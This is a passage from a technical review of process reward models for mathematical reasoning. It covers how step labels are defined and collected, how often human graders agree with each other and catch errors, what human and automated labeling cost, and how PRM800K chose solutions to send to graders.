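Labeling the steps after the first error gets more training data out of each solution, but there is little evidence that these labels improve a PRM more than an equal number of labels up to the first error. In best-of-64 tests, a PRM trained on all the labels solved 79.2% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 78.0% for one trained on the same solutions only up to the first error. When the researchers added enough solutions to the second PRM's training set to equalize the number of labels, it also reached 79.2%. On AIME 2024, the PRM trained on all the labels solved seven of 30 problems, compared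 with six and five for the other two, a difference too small to show whether labels after the first error have a distinct benefit.

A developer who uses the labels as rewards also has to decide how heavily to penalize an error that the solver later corrects. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) penalizes wrong thoughts even in solutions that reach the right answer, but makes the penalty proportional to the solver's success rate on the problem. If the maximum penalty is 1, the penalty for a wrong thought is 0.25 on a problem the solver gets right in two of eight attempts, and 1 on a problem it always gets right. The lower penalty on hard problems lets the solver experiment more freely.

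*P2S* (2026) gives later steps more weight, to allow a "grace period" for early missteps. The weight of step $i$ is the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-i})$. If the numbering starts at 1, the first step has a weight of 0.73 and the fifth 0.99, so a mistake in the first step still counts about three-quarters as much as one in the fifth.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) aims to shorten solutions, and credits a step only if it raises the model's confidence in the right answer above its previous high. Suppose that confidence is 0.6 after step 1 of solution B, drops to 0.1 after the wrong addition, and returns to 0.6 with the correction. The correction gets no credit because it only restores the previous high. This rule stops a model from gaining credit by making mistakes and then fixing them, but it can also give a valuable correction the same score as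 a redundant step.

### Interfaces for labeling long solutions

The labeling interface can impose one of these rules without the annotator noticing. *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, the documentation for the annotation tool Potato, describes two modes. In the first, the annotator clicks on the first wrong step, and the tool marks every earlier step correct and every later one incorrect. This takes one click for a 26-step solution with one error, but it would mark the correction in solution B as incorrect. The documentation recommends this mode when an error is assumed to be unrecoverable. In the second mode, the annotator rates each step separately, which takes 26 clicks for the same solution.

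The second mode can also include a neutral rating. Potato then stores neutral as 0 and leaves unrated steps empty, so that a PRM doesn't learn to treat them as neutral. Potato describes a correct step as one that "helped" and an incorrect step as one that "hurt", so an annotator who takes this literally will grade whether a step made progress rather than whether it is true.

He and colleagues avoided some of this confusion by asking separate questions about each DeltaBench section:

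- Does it introduce a new strategy?
- Is it useful for reaching the right answer?
- Does it contain an error? If so, the annotator identifies the first wrong step, explains the error and corrects it.
- Does it reflect on earlier work, and if so, is the reflection correct?

If steps 2 and 3 of solution B were one section and steps 4 and 5 another, this form would record both the mistake and the successful correction. It also separates correctness from usefulness, which PRM800K combines in a single rating. The annotators judged 27% of sections redundant and about 68% of reflections useless. Those figures are for reasoning models from around the start of 2025, on solutions the researchers selected as likely to contain errors. The extra detail makes more work for the annotators, who must answer at least 64 questions for a typical solution with 16 sections.

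## How often people misjudge a step

Graders make mistakes even when a project has settled what a step is and what "correct" means. Their error rate is hard to measure because the usual check is to compare one grader's labels with another's. If the labels differ, at least one is wrong unless the step is ambiguous, but graders who agree may have missed the same error. Agreement is therefore only indirect evidence of accuracy. Testing graders on steps with known errors is more direct but rarer.

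### Two raters on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues screened 91 candidates to grade GSM8K solutions. Each candidate looked for the first major mistake in four solutions on which three of the researchers agreed, and only 21 got at least three right, as required to pass.

A test of only four solutions is weak, because a candidate who finds the right step 60% of the time would still pass 48% of the time. The researchers later checked the 21 graders on the training problems that two people had labeled, and dropped four whose labels matched the other grader's less than 75% of the time. When the researchers inspected the disagreements, they found that those four were usually the ones who were wrong.

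The remaining graders agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915. Uesato and colleagues warn that these figures are slightly too high, because they used the same duplicate labels to decide which graders to drop. They expect the effect to be small, since most graders agreed with others either very often or rarely.

Agreement was much weaker when raters checked right-answer solutions for trace errors. Two raters gave the same verdict on whether a whole solution was sound 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34. Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance, so the two reported figures reveal the third:

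$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.87 - 0.34}{1 - 0.34} \approx 0.80$$

Chance agreement is about 80% because nearly all these solutions are sound. If each rater flags 11% of solutions at random, both will pass about 79% and both will flag about 1%. At the actual agreement rate of 87%, both would pass about 82%, both would flag about 5%, and they would disagree on 13%. When one rater flags a solution, the other also flags it only about 40% of the time.

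For the first wrong step, the figures imply chance agreement of only about 6%, because a rater can choose among several steps. That is why 92% and 0.915 are so close. (Six percent is low for solutions that average six steps, but even 20% would leave kappa at 0.90.)

The two raters never flagged the same solution from the solver with the lowest trace error. One rater or the other flagged 6.8% of its solutions, and averaging the two raters' rates gives its trace error of 3.4%.

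Uesato and colleagues think the gap arises because a solution with a wrong answer often has one clear mistake, while a wrong step in a right-answer solution can be subtle. Raters also made some plain errors. The researchers printed five randomly chosen right-answer solutions that raters had marked as flawed, and they reject one of the verdicts, in which the rater had objected to a blank line before the final answer.

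### Experts on harder problems

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators who knew mathematics at a doctoral level and required them to pass an exam and take a tutorial. Three annotators looked for the first error in each solution. If their labels differed, a fourth annotator joined, then a fifth if necessary, until three agreed. The researchers discarded solutions on which no three of the five agreed, as well as the few wrong-answer solutions (under 1%) in which the annotators found no error. In total, they discarded about 30% of the solutions.

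The annotators worked with reference solutions because hesitating over unfamiliar problems had made their work slower and worse. They were still instructed to verify every step. The table shows the percentage of kept solutions that needed each number of annotators to get three matching labels.

| Problem set | Flawed: first three agreed | Flawed: needed a fourth | Flawed: needed a fifth | Correct: first three agreed |
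| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 66.7 | 21.3 | 12.1 | 95.9 |
| MATH | 59.4 | 24.4 | 16.2 | 91.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8 | 24.1 | 23.1 | 85.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 80.1 |

Annotators agree less often on flawed solutions than on correct ones, partly because three annotators who all find an error must also name the same step, while those who find none only have to mark the solution correct. Agreement on both kinds of solution also falls steadily as the problems get harder.

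Agreement was lower than it appears in the table, which leaves out the discarded solutions. The first three annotators agreed on 66% of the solutions kept. Since nearly all the discards were for lack of agreement, they agreed on about 46% of all the solutions they graded.

Annotators probably disagree mainly because some solutions are hard or ambiguous, not because they are careless. If every annotator were equally likely to slip on every solution, a fourth annotator would settle most disputes. A fourth annotator settled 25.6% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. If slips were random, only about 9% would then have needed a fifth, but 26.6% did, so the disputes cluster on particular solutions.

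*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of benchmark to science and logic, with 3,595 solutions in nine subdomains. The annotators had bachelor's degrees, which had to be in the relevant subject for the science problems, and could skip solutions they didn't know enough to judge. Three people labeled each solution and gave reasons. If they disagreed, each saw the others' labels and reasons, and could accept them or write a rebuttal. In a second round, they read the rebuttals and could change their minds. The team kept a solution if at least two of the three labels then matched.

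The discard rate was about 15%, half that of ProcessBench. But the rule was looser, and discussion can produce agreement by persuading the one person who was right to switch, so the lower rate doesn't show that the material was easier or the graders better. As in ProcessBench, annotators agreed less often about flawed solutions. In physics, all three agreed on 79.9% of flawed solutions and 93.4% of correct ones. In abductive reasoning (inferring a likely cause from observations), they agreed on 71.0% and 91.1%. Sun and colleagues credit the discussion rounds for the high agreement, so these figures seem to describe labels after discussion, not independent judgements.

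On some tasks, annotators agree almost completely about where the first mistake is. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of model-written solutions to simple tasks such as sorting words. At least three people without special expertise labeled the first mistake in each of 1,200 solutions. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but allows more than two raters, was between 0.979 and 0.998 on the four tasks. Tyen and colleagues had chosen tasks where mistakes are unambiguous, so these non-experts agreed far more often than the doctoral-level annotators did on olympiad problems.

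### What happens when a benchmark drops the disputed solutions

Keeping only the solutions that three experts label the same way makes a test's labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier, because experts are most likely to disagree about the subtlest errors. Suppose a benchmark drops 30% of its solutions, and a judge is right on 90% of the solutions it keeps and 50% of those it drops. The judge will score 90% on the benchmark, although it is right on only 78% of all the solutions.

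Dropping solutions that annotators disagree on can also distort the measured share of right-answer solutions that contain a wrong step. Suppose 60 of 100 right-answer solutions are flawed, and annotators fail to agree on 40% of the flawed ones and 15% of the sound ones. The benchmark keeps 36 flawed and 34 sound solutions, so the flawed share appears to be 51% instead of 60%. ProcessBench's 51.8% for Omni-MATH may be too low for this reason. Zheng and colleagues do not say how many of the discarded solutions had right answers, so nobody can correct the figure.

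A better practice is to keep disputed items and mark them. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had specialists review every sentence of model-written arguments about law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. When only one reviewer objected to a sentence, the researchers labeled it "ambiguous" and kept it in the data but excluded it from scoring. Ambiguous sentences made up 16% to 23% of the total, depending on the subject.

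### Testing people on known errors

Graders can agree on a label that is wrong. Suppose a step contains a subtle error that each grader has a 30% chance of noticing. Two independent graders will both catch it 9% of the time and both miss it 49% of the time. They agree in 58% of cases, and in most of those both are wrong.

A test with known errors avoids this problem. Recchia and colleagues measured human experts on several kinds of material, with these results in percent:

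| Material | Flawed items caught | Sound items passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short programs, half with a planted bug | 97.8 | 99.1 |
| Sentences about surgery (three clinicians voting) | 89.7 | 91.5 |
| Sentences about Lojban grammar | 86.7 | 98.8 |
| Sentences about law | 81.6 | 96.4 |
| A model's answers to hard medical questions | 44.4 | 91.9 |

In every row, the experts were better at accepting correct work than at catching flaws. The medical result was by far the worst. The researchers had selected questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong, and a single clinician, reading GPT-4's argument without an answer key, accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The figures for surgery, Lojban and law overstate the experts' accuracy because they leave out the ambiguous sentences.

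The programmers' near-perfect score contrasts with an earlier result from OpenAI. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and asked other contractors to review it. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each task, but they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than a language model did. The researchers attribute this mainly to people writing short reviews. They also mention that reviewers lacked knowledge of particular code libraries and that some bugs were hard to spot.

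The task format may explain part of the contrast. Recchia's programmers had to support each verdict with either one test case that the program failed or four that it passed, while OpenAI's reviewers wrote free-form comments. The programs and bugs also differed between the studies, so this is only a plausible explanation. Mathematics graders could make similar checks by substituting numbers into a formula or solving a small case.

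Experts did worst when an argument reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning. Recchia and colleagues had expert programmers explain what was wrong with written arguments about code. Their explanations matched the reference explanation 59.6% of the time when the argument's conclusion about the code was wrong, but 26.4% of the time when only the reasoning was wrong. A language model judged the matches, and the researchers suspect that some of the flaws were ambiguous. Still, the result fits the kappa of 0.34 for right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems.

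### What graders tend to miss

There is little direct evidence on which mistakes people miss when grading steps, but research on spreadsheets offers a guide. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) measured how many of 97 naturally occurring errors human inspectors found. They caught 56% overall, with 69% of execution errors (the right plan carried out wrongly) and 48% of planning errors (the wrong plan). In a written solution, "4 × 6 = 26" is an execution error, and adding the rolls a baker sold instead of subtracting them is a planning error. To notice a planning error, a grader has to compare the step with the problem, because the arithmetic may be correct.

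An omitted case is even harder to judge, because no line is false. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues had annotators mark the conclusion wrong if the proof as a whole leaves out a case, much as OpenAI did for PRM800K. If the gap is in an intermediate result, the annotator marks the step that states that result. For example, a solver who splits a proof into positive and negative numbers might prove the positive case only for whole numbers. The step that concludes the positive case is then wrong, and so is every step that depends on it.

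Unjustified claims take extra work to grade. When a solution covered a second case with only the phrase "by a similar argument", Hard2Verify's annotators had to check that the argument carried over. They also had to check that every theorem's conditions held. A grader in a hurry is likely to accept an unjustified claim because it looks like ordinary mathematical writing.

People also miss simple counting mistakes. One PRM800K grader accepted 26 as a three-digit integer. A right answer can easily hide such a mistake. In one BIG-Bench Mistake example, the task is to sort four words, and the fourth step lists only three, leaving out "hypochlorite". The last step puts the word back in the right place, so a reader who checks only the final list will find nothing wrong.

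In science, graders may misjudge steps more from missing knowledge than from inattention. Of the four science subjects in LSR-Ben, biology had the largest share of errors that came from false background knowledge (43.5%) and the lowest agreement on flawed solutions (69.6%). Four subjects give at most a hint, but the pattern makes sense because a grader who can recheck a calculation may still not know that a stated fact is false.

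### Reference solutions

A reference solution helps a grader who doesn't know how to solve the problem, but it can also bias the grader against other valid methods, as Lightman and colleagues feared. Uesato and colleagues saw a similar problem when they asked annotators to write a corrected version of each wrong step. Some annotators stayed too close to the reference even when the solution was following another valid approach. The researchers dropped the corrections, partly because they had no easy way to measure agreement on them.

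Pandit and colleagues gave annotators official solutions but told them that each was only one example of a valid approach. This is a sensible compromise between Zheng's practice and that of Lightman and colleagues, who showed only the final answer. None of these teams had people grade the same solutions with and without a reference, a comparison that would measure the bias.

Graders form expectations even from a final answer. Recchia and colleagues accidentally tested the effect of expectations when, partway through the medical grading, they told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right. The clinician who graded every question then agreed with the model less often (57.6%, down from 69.1%) and with the answer key more often (57.6%, up from 45.6%). The other clinicians did not change significantly. So a warning can make a lenient grader more careful, but not reliably.

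### More graders and someone to settle disputes

Adding graders helps only if the project combines their labels well. The table gives the chance of catching an error when three independent graders are equally likely to notice it.

| Rule | Easy error (80% notice it) | Subtle error (30% notice it) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One grader | 80% | 30% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 22% |
| Any of three, then an adjudicator who recognizes real errors | 99% | 66% |

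Majority voting makes grading more reliable for easy errors but less reliable for subtle ones, because the one person who noticed the error is outvoted. An adjudicator who reviews every objection can still catch those errors, but also has to reject more false alarms. If each of three graders independently flags 5% of sound solutions by mistake, about 14% of sound solutions will get at least one flag.

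Uesato and colleagues had two people label each solution in their validation set and settled the differences themselves. For the training set, they used double labeling only to judge the graders. Double labeling used this way finds careless graders, as does PRM800K's requirement of 75% agreement with gold labels, but it does not correct the errors that careful graders share. Qualification tests have the same limit because researchers build them from solutions whose errors they agree on, so passing shows only that someone can find clear mistakes.

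### Help from models

In 2023, a model would have been little help to people labeling steps. Tyen and colleagues found that GPT-4, the best model they tested, located the mistake in only 52.9% of solutions, on tasks where people hardly ever disagreed. The reasoning models tested in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) do far better on the same benchmark.

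The best evidence that a model can improve human grading comes from McAleese and colleagues. They took answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated flawless, and had a model write a critique of each. When a critique described a possible problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of those cases, the reviewer found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, the rating fell that far only 6% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the 24% covers only answers the model had singled out, though choosing which answers to recheck is itself useful.

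The model also reported problems that did not exist. People working with it wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, but included more false or trivial complaints. The model by itself included even more. People often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. This suggests that assistance helps people reject false alarms more than it helps them find problems the model missed.

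A person who only audits a model's labels may therefore overlook errors the model missed. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a human inspector checked 180 solutions that GPT-5.6 had marked as flawed. The inspector read the steps before each reported error to see whether an earlier one was wrong. All 180 solutions contained a wrong step. The inspector also read 30 solutions that the model had passed, with the correct answers at hand, and confirmed 29. The last was too ambiguous to decide. These results are reassuring, but 30 solutions are too few to rule out a miss rate of several percent.

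Pandit and colleagues let their annotators consult language models, which creates a further problem when the labels will be used to test models. If an annotator accepts a model's mistaken judgment of a step, the benchmark will reward models that share the mistake. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) avoided this by hiding the models' judgments from its three annotators. A project can combine the two approaches by having people grade without help first, then showing them the model's objections and recording any label they change.

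## What step labels cost compared with final-answer labels

Adding a second annotator and an adjudicator makes human labels more reliable but also more expensive. How their cost compares with that of final-answer labels depends on whether a program can check the answer.

If a program can check the final answer, an outcome label costs almost nothing once someone has written the reference answer, and all the money spent on human step labels is extra. Uesato and colleagues measured human supervision in tokens per question: their solver trained on final answers needed 1 to 4, while the one that imitated human solutions needed hundreds. They used only one dataset, partly because recruiting people who can grade the reasoning has a large up-front cost.

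If no program can check the answer, as with most proofs, a person has to read the solution to label either its steps or its final answer. Lightman and colleagues argue that the two kinds of label then cost about the same, because a grader who judges a whole solution is already looking for its first mistake.

### Where the equal-cost argument holds

Labeling the steps of a correct solution should take little extra work, because a careful grader has to check every step before passing the solution, and the verdict "correct" then labels them all. It takes more work if the project asks for more than correctness. PRM800K's graders, for example, also had to decide whether each correct step was positive or neutral.

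An outcome grader can reject a flawed solution for any valid reason, without finding the first error. In OpenAI's commented record, the solution gives 320,000 as a factor of 200,000. A grader could reject that in seconds without an answer key, because it is larger than 200,000, but would need longer to trace the mistake to step 3.

Having several people grade each solution widens the cost gap between step labels and final-answer labels, because graders can agree that a solution is flawed without naming the same step. The flawed solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept in ProcessBench needed an average of 3.5 annotators on GSM8K and 3.8 on Omni-MATH to get three matching labels. Three annotators would have been enough for outcome labels whenever all three found some error.

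The argument does not apply to labels after the first error. If the first error is equally likely at any of 16 steps, a grader who stops there reads an average of 8.5 steps instead of all 16. Pandit and colleagues had every step labeled in Hard2Verify. Their accuracy figures imply that 158 of the 200 solutions contained an error, and the graders marked 780 steps wrong. At most 158 of those steps were first errors, so at least 622 of the 1,860 labels, about a third, came after a first error.

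Still, people who grade whole proofs often locate the errors too. The experts recruited by Gonzalez and colleagues scored each proof, wrote a justification, and marked where the errors were. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), judges labeled proofs correct or incorrect, justified each verdict in writing, and could comment on individual sentences. A justification for rejecting a proof normally identifies an error, though not always the first. This supports Lightman and colleagues, but neither project timed its graders with and without the extra work.

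For very long tasks, outcome labels can cost more than step labels. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a project that trained a model to summarize books by supervising the summary of each part. Judging only the final summary would have required someone to know the whole book.

### Recorded times and prices

OpenAI published no total cost for PRM800K, but it released the time spent on each solution. In the commented record, the grader spent 278 seconds giving seven ratings, about 40 seconds each, and stopped at step 3. This record may not be typical. Lightman and colleagues don't report the distribution of times, but anyone can calculate it from the released data.

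If each of the 101,599 solutions took 2 to 10 minutes to grade and graders earned $20 to $60 an hour, their wages came to roughly $70,000 to $1 million, or 6 to 94 cents per label. Both the times and the hourly rates are guesses, and the total leaves out Scale's fees and the researchers' time.

Two later projects report what they paid. For *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) paid 13 people about $37 a day each for three days to label every step of 2,866 solutions to problems with images. That comes to $1,443, or 50 cents per solution and 5 cents per step. Sun and colleagues paid each annotator $2 per solution, after a pilot in which one solution took about ten minutes. With three annotators per solution and a discard rate of about 15%, each solution they kept cost about $7.

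| Project | What graders recorded | Time per solution | Pay per solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRM800K (one record) | Ratings up to the first error | 4.6 minutes | Not published |
| Wang, Gao and colleagues | A label for every step | 6.5 minutes, assuming 8-hour days | $0.50 |
| Sun and colleagues | First error, its type and the reason | 10 minutes per annotator | $2 per annotator |
| Pandit and colleagues | A label for every step | 2.5 hours, including reviews | Not published |

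The two prices differ mostly because of wages, which were about $4.60 an hour in one project and $12 in the other. Hard2Verify took far longer than the rest because its graders checked olympiad proofs and its total includes three rounds of review. It averaged 16 minutes per step, compared with about 42 seconds for Wang and Gao's team.

There is no published price for grading olympiad proofs step by step, but *PriorProof* (2026) paid mathematical experts $1,500 for about two hours of comparing formal proofs, or about $750 an hour. At that rate, Hard2Verify's 500 hours would have cost $375,000, compared with $25,000 at $50 an hour. High pay did not guarantee care, since one set of PriorProof responses had a median response time of about seven seconds.

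### Four ways to label one solution

Take a 16-step solution with 50 tokens per step and its first error at step 11. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- A person takes ten minutes, as in Sun's pilot, and earns between $12 and $50 an hour.
- A small open model on one rented GPU writes 2,000 tokens a second across many parallel requests. The GPU costs $2.40 an hour, the price that *Features as Rewards* (2026) reports for an Nvidia H200.
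- A model judge writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict.
- A leading commercial model costs $20 per million tokens written. This is a round figure, not a quoted price.

A rollout from step 1 adds 15 steps, a rollout from step 2 adds 14, and so on, so one rollout from each step adds a total of 120 steps, or 6,000 tokens. Eight rollouts from each step total 48,000 tokens.

| Method | Time | Tokens written | Cost |
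| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person | 10 minutes | – | $2 to $8 |
| Three people | 30 minutes | – | $6 to $25 |
| Eight rollouts from every step | 24 GPU-seconds | 48,000 | $0.016 |
| Eight rollouts per test, with binary search | 5 GPU-seconds | 9,200 | $0.003 |
| Open model judge | 4 GPU-seconds | 8,000 | $0.003 |
| Commercial model judge | Depends on the provider | 8,000 | $0.16 |

The computing costs are the least certain figures, but even if the GPU were ten times slower, rollouts from every step would cost 16 cents, less than a tenth of the cost of the cheapest human grading. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, ddkang also estimates that high-quality human data costs more than computing for post-training as a whole.

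Measurements from other projects suggest that the estimates for judges are reasonable. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge on one Nvidia H100 handled 61 to 109 requests a minute, with prompts of about 7,000 tokens. At $2.40 an hour for the GPU, each request costs less than a tenth of a cent. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best open judges matched leading commercial ones at 1% to 10% of the cost. Those judges passed or failed whole proofs, so the result doesn't show that the open ones locate errors equally well.

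The type of automatic label also affects the cost. Lee and colleagues found that measuring a step's progress with a second model's rollouts used 2.4 times as many tokens as ordinary rollouts and took 17% longer. Their method, CPMI, was much faster than either, but even the slowest of the three would cost only about two cents for the solution in the table.

Small costs add up when a judge scores every attempt during reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards* describes a run with 32,768 samples at each of 300 training steps, or about 9.8 million samples. At the table's prices, judging them all would cost about $26,000 with the open model and $1.6 million with the commercial one. Judging fewer attempts reduces the cost. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* used its judge only on failed attempts in one experiment, and the number of requests per training step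 fell from about 116 to 14 as the model improved.

People can also annotate once per problem instead of once per solution. For *HaPRL* (2026), which trains a model to search images for details, one annotator recorded how to find the answer to each of 1,104 questions. This took about 1.5 minutes per question, or 27.6 hours in total. The researchers reused these records in every training run, where a model judge compared the trained model's attempts with them.

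### What the price per label leaves out

A project pays for much more grading than ends up in its training set. Uesato and colleagues started with three solutions to each of 675 training problems and had a fifth of the problems graded twice, which makes about 2,430 gradings. Screening 91 candidate graders on four solutions each added 364. The final training set had 1,560 solutions, so each took about 1.8 gradings. The researchers also paid for corrected steps that they never used.

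Human labeling cost more for testing than for training. To measure trace error, two people each graded 200 solutions from each of ten models, for a total of 4,000 gradings. Developers who collect no step labels for training still face this expense if they want people to check whether a model's reasoning is sound.

PRM800K had similar overheads. Lightman and colleagues left about 26% of the labels out of training, which raised the cost of each label they used by about a third. Each candidate for phase 2, including those who failed, first had to grade 30 solutions, which takes 2.3 hours at 278 seconds per solution.

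Writing instructions, training graders and checking labels also take time. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) had two experts grade the same 108 solutions and discuss their disagreements before the main grading began. Experts then graded over 40% of the solutions twice. Pandit and colleagues ran several pilot rounds and revised their instructions after each one. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judging agents that operate computers, includes dispute review and a second check of hard cases in its total of roughly 800 hours.

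The most extreme case is a video captioning project. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the largest cost was training annotators, who typically needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid practice to reach 90% accuracy. If that practice were full-time at $12 an hour, it would cost roughly $2,900 to $5,800 per person. Spread over 1,000 graded solutions, the training would add $3 to $6 to the cost of each, more than the $2 for the grading itself. Mathematics graders may need much less training, since many already have the main skill.

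Better tools can reduce this expense. After several hundred proofs, *The Open Proof Corpus* began showing judges a model-written summary of possible problems in each proof. The judges said this made them considerably faster and more accurate.

### The cost of a useful label

Many labels add little to a PRM's training, because most steps are correct and easy to recognize as such. Wang and Gao's graders marked 7,691 of 26,950 steps wrong, so each wrong step they found cost 19 cents, compared with 5 cents per label. Hard2Verify took more than three hours of work for each flawed solution identified.

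Automatic labels also cost more per solution when a project discards the doubtful ones. In the example above, rollouts from every step and a verdict from the open judge cost about 1.9 cents per solution. If consensus filtering keeps 40% of the solutions, each one kept costs 4.7 cents, which is still far less than a human grader costs.

Comparing methods by cost per correct label would nearly always favor automatic ones, but it doesn't account for which errors they miss. Suppose a commercial judge model checks 100 flawed and 100 sound solutions at 16 cents each. It catches 75 of the flawed ones, at 43 cents per catch, and passes the other 25 along with all 100 sound ones. A person then reads those 125 solutions at $8.33 each and catches 15 of the 25 remaining flawed ones. Each of the person's catches costs about $69, or about 160 times as much as one of the model's.

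Those 15 labels may still be worth buying, because they mark errors that a PRM could not have learned about from this judge. The $69 cost is high mainly because the grader has to read 100 sound solutions to find those errors. Choosing solutions more carefully can lower the cost, and Lightman and colleagues estimated that their selection method made step labeling about 2.6 times as efficient.

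## Which solutions to send to graders

When each solution costs dollars to grade, a project should pick the ones that will improve its PRM the most. The simplest approach is uniform sampling, which gives every solution the model writes the same chance of being graded. Much of the grading then goes to steps the PRM already judges correctly. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* describes a set of 565,096 solutions with rollout labels, in which only 3.57% of steps are labeled wrong. A PRM trained on a random quarter of that set reached an F1 score of 63.4, compared with 65.1 for the full set, so most of the other solutions added little.

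Grading solutions with obvious mistakes also wastes effort. In one example from Lightman and colleagues, GPT-4 was averaging the scores of 30 students and rewrote 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2 as 80 × 21 + 720 + 100. Their PRM marked that step as wrong, so the same label from a grader would have added no new information.

Another of their examples did fool the PRM. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The problem is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution counts five ways to exchange balls of the same color, one per color. But Bob then has two balls of the color Alice gave him and can return either, so there are ten ways, and the answer is 1/3, not 1/6. A grader's label on that step would correct the PRM.

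### Why a convincing wrong answer exposes a mistake

Lightman and colleagues sent graders convincing solutions with wrong final answers. They call a solution convincing if the current PRM scores it highly.

If a solution has a wrong answer but a high PRM score, the PRM must have misjudged at least one step. A wrong answer means that some step is wrong. The solution's score is the product of its step scores, and a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed the smallest of them. If the score is 0.85, the PRM gave every step at least 0.85, including the wrong one. So a program can detect that the PRM made a mistake before anyone reads the solution, and the grader only has to find where. Labeling that step has a large effect on training, because the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

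This reasoning fails for low scores. The PRM scored the commented PRM800K solution about the greatest common factor at 0.011, so it may already have rated the bad step as wrong.

### The selection loop

In each round of PRM800K's second phase, the researchers sampled N solutions to each problem, sent graders the K wrong-answer solutions that the current PRM scored highest, and retrained the PRM on all the labels collected so far. Once retraining leads the PRM to give the miscount in the ball problem a low score, solutions with that error should drop down the ranking, and graders should see others in their place.

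K can apply to each problem or to the whole dataset. Suppose the PRM has scored five solutions to two problems, and the project can afford to grade two of the solutions.

| Solution | Problem | Final answer | PRM score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Baker's rolls | Right | 0.93 |
| 2 | Baker's rolls | Wrong | 0.85 |
| 3 | Baker's rolls | Wrong | 0.70 |
| 4 | x² + x = 0 | Wrong | 0.25 |
| 5 | x² + x = 0 | Wrong | 0.04 |

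Keeping one solution per problem sends solutions 2 and 4 to the graders, while keeping two overall sends solutions 2 and 3. Solution 1 isn't sent either way because its answer is right.

Choosing overall spends the grading budget on the solutions the PRM misjudges most, but solutions 2 and 3 may contain the same mistake. Choosing per problem covers more problems but means grading solution 4, which the PRM already scores low. Lightman and colleagues tried both versions but could not afford to compare them at full scale. OmegaPRM, the automated method from Luo and colleagues, pursues both aims in turn. It first favors rollouts from states it has rarely visited, then gradually shifts to the rollouts with the highest value.

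Some indirect evidence favors covering many problems. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, trained a PRM on 100,000 solutions, each to a different problem, and it scored 67.3 on ProcessBench. A PRM trained on PRM800K, which has several times as many examples but at most 12,000 problems, scored 57.5. They attribute the higher score to the variety of problems. That may be right, but the datasets also differ in who labeled them and which model wrote the solutions.

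### The 2.6-fold gain

To measure how much selection helped, Lightman and colleagues again used their large PRM in place of human graders. They trained a small PRM, the selector, on one solution to each problem and had it score 1,000 solutions per problem. From each 1,000 they chose a training sample. Four-fifths of the sample were the wrong-answer solutions that the selector scored highest, and the other fifth were the highest-scoring of the remaining solutions, whether right or wrong. The last fifth kept the data from consisting almost entirely of wrong answers.

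The large PRM labeled the chosen solutions, and the researchers trained new small PRMs on samples of different sizes. They tested each PRM by letting it choose among 500 solutions per problem. They fitted one line to the results with selection and another to the results with uniform sampling. By comparing the slopes, they estimate that selection makes labeling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

If accuracy rises linearly with the number of labeled solutions, that ratio means that 100 selected solutions improve the PRM as much as 260 random ones. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number, the reduction in labeling depends on scale. An improvement that takes ten times as much random data would take only 2.4 times as much selected data, since $10^{1/2.6} \approx 2.4$, and one that takes 100 times as much random data would take 5.9 times as much selected data. The ratio of 2.6 is a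 rough summary of one experiment, and other projects may see a different reduction.

The PRM trained on the largest selected sample, 200 solutions per problem, fell slightly below the trend. Lightman and colleagues' best explanation is that 200 is a large part of the 1,000 available, which limits how varied the selected solutions can be. A larger sample also has to include less convincing solutions. If half of the 1,000 have wrong answers, a sample of ten takes the most convincing 1.6% of those, while a sample of 200 takes the most convincing 32%.

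They also tried retraining the selector on the new labels between rounds, as they had done for PRM800K. The process was unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting PRMs were no better. They still expect some form of retraining to help, but say they have no concrete evidence. The ten rounds used to collect PRM800K therefore rest partly on the assumption that retraining helps.

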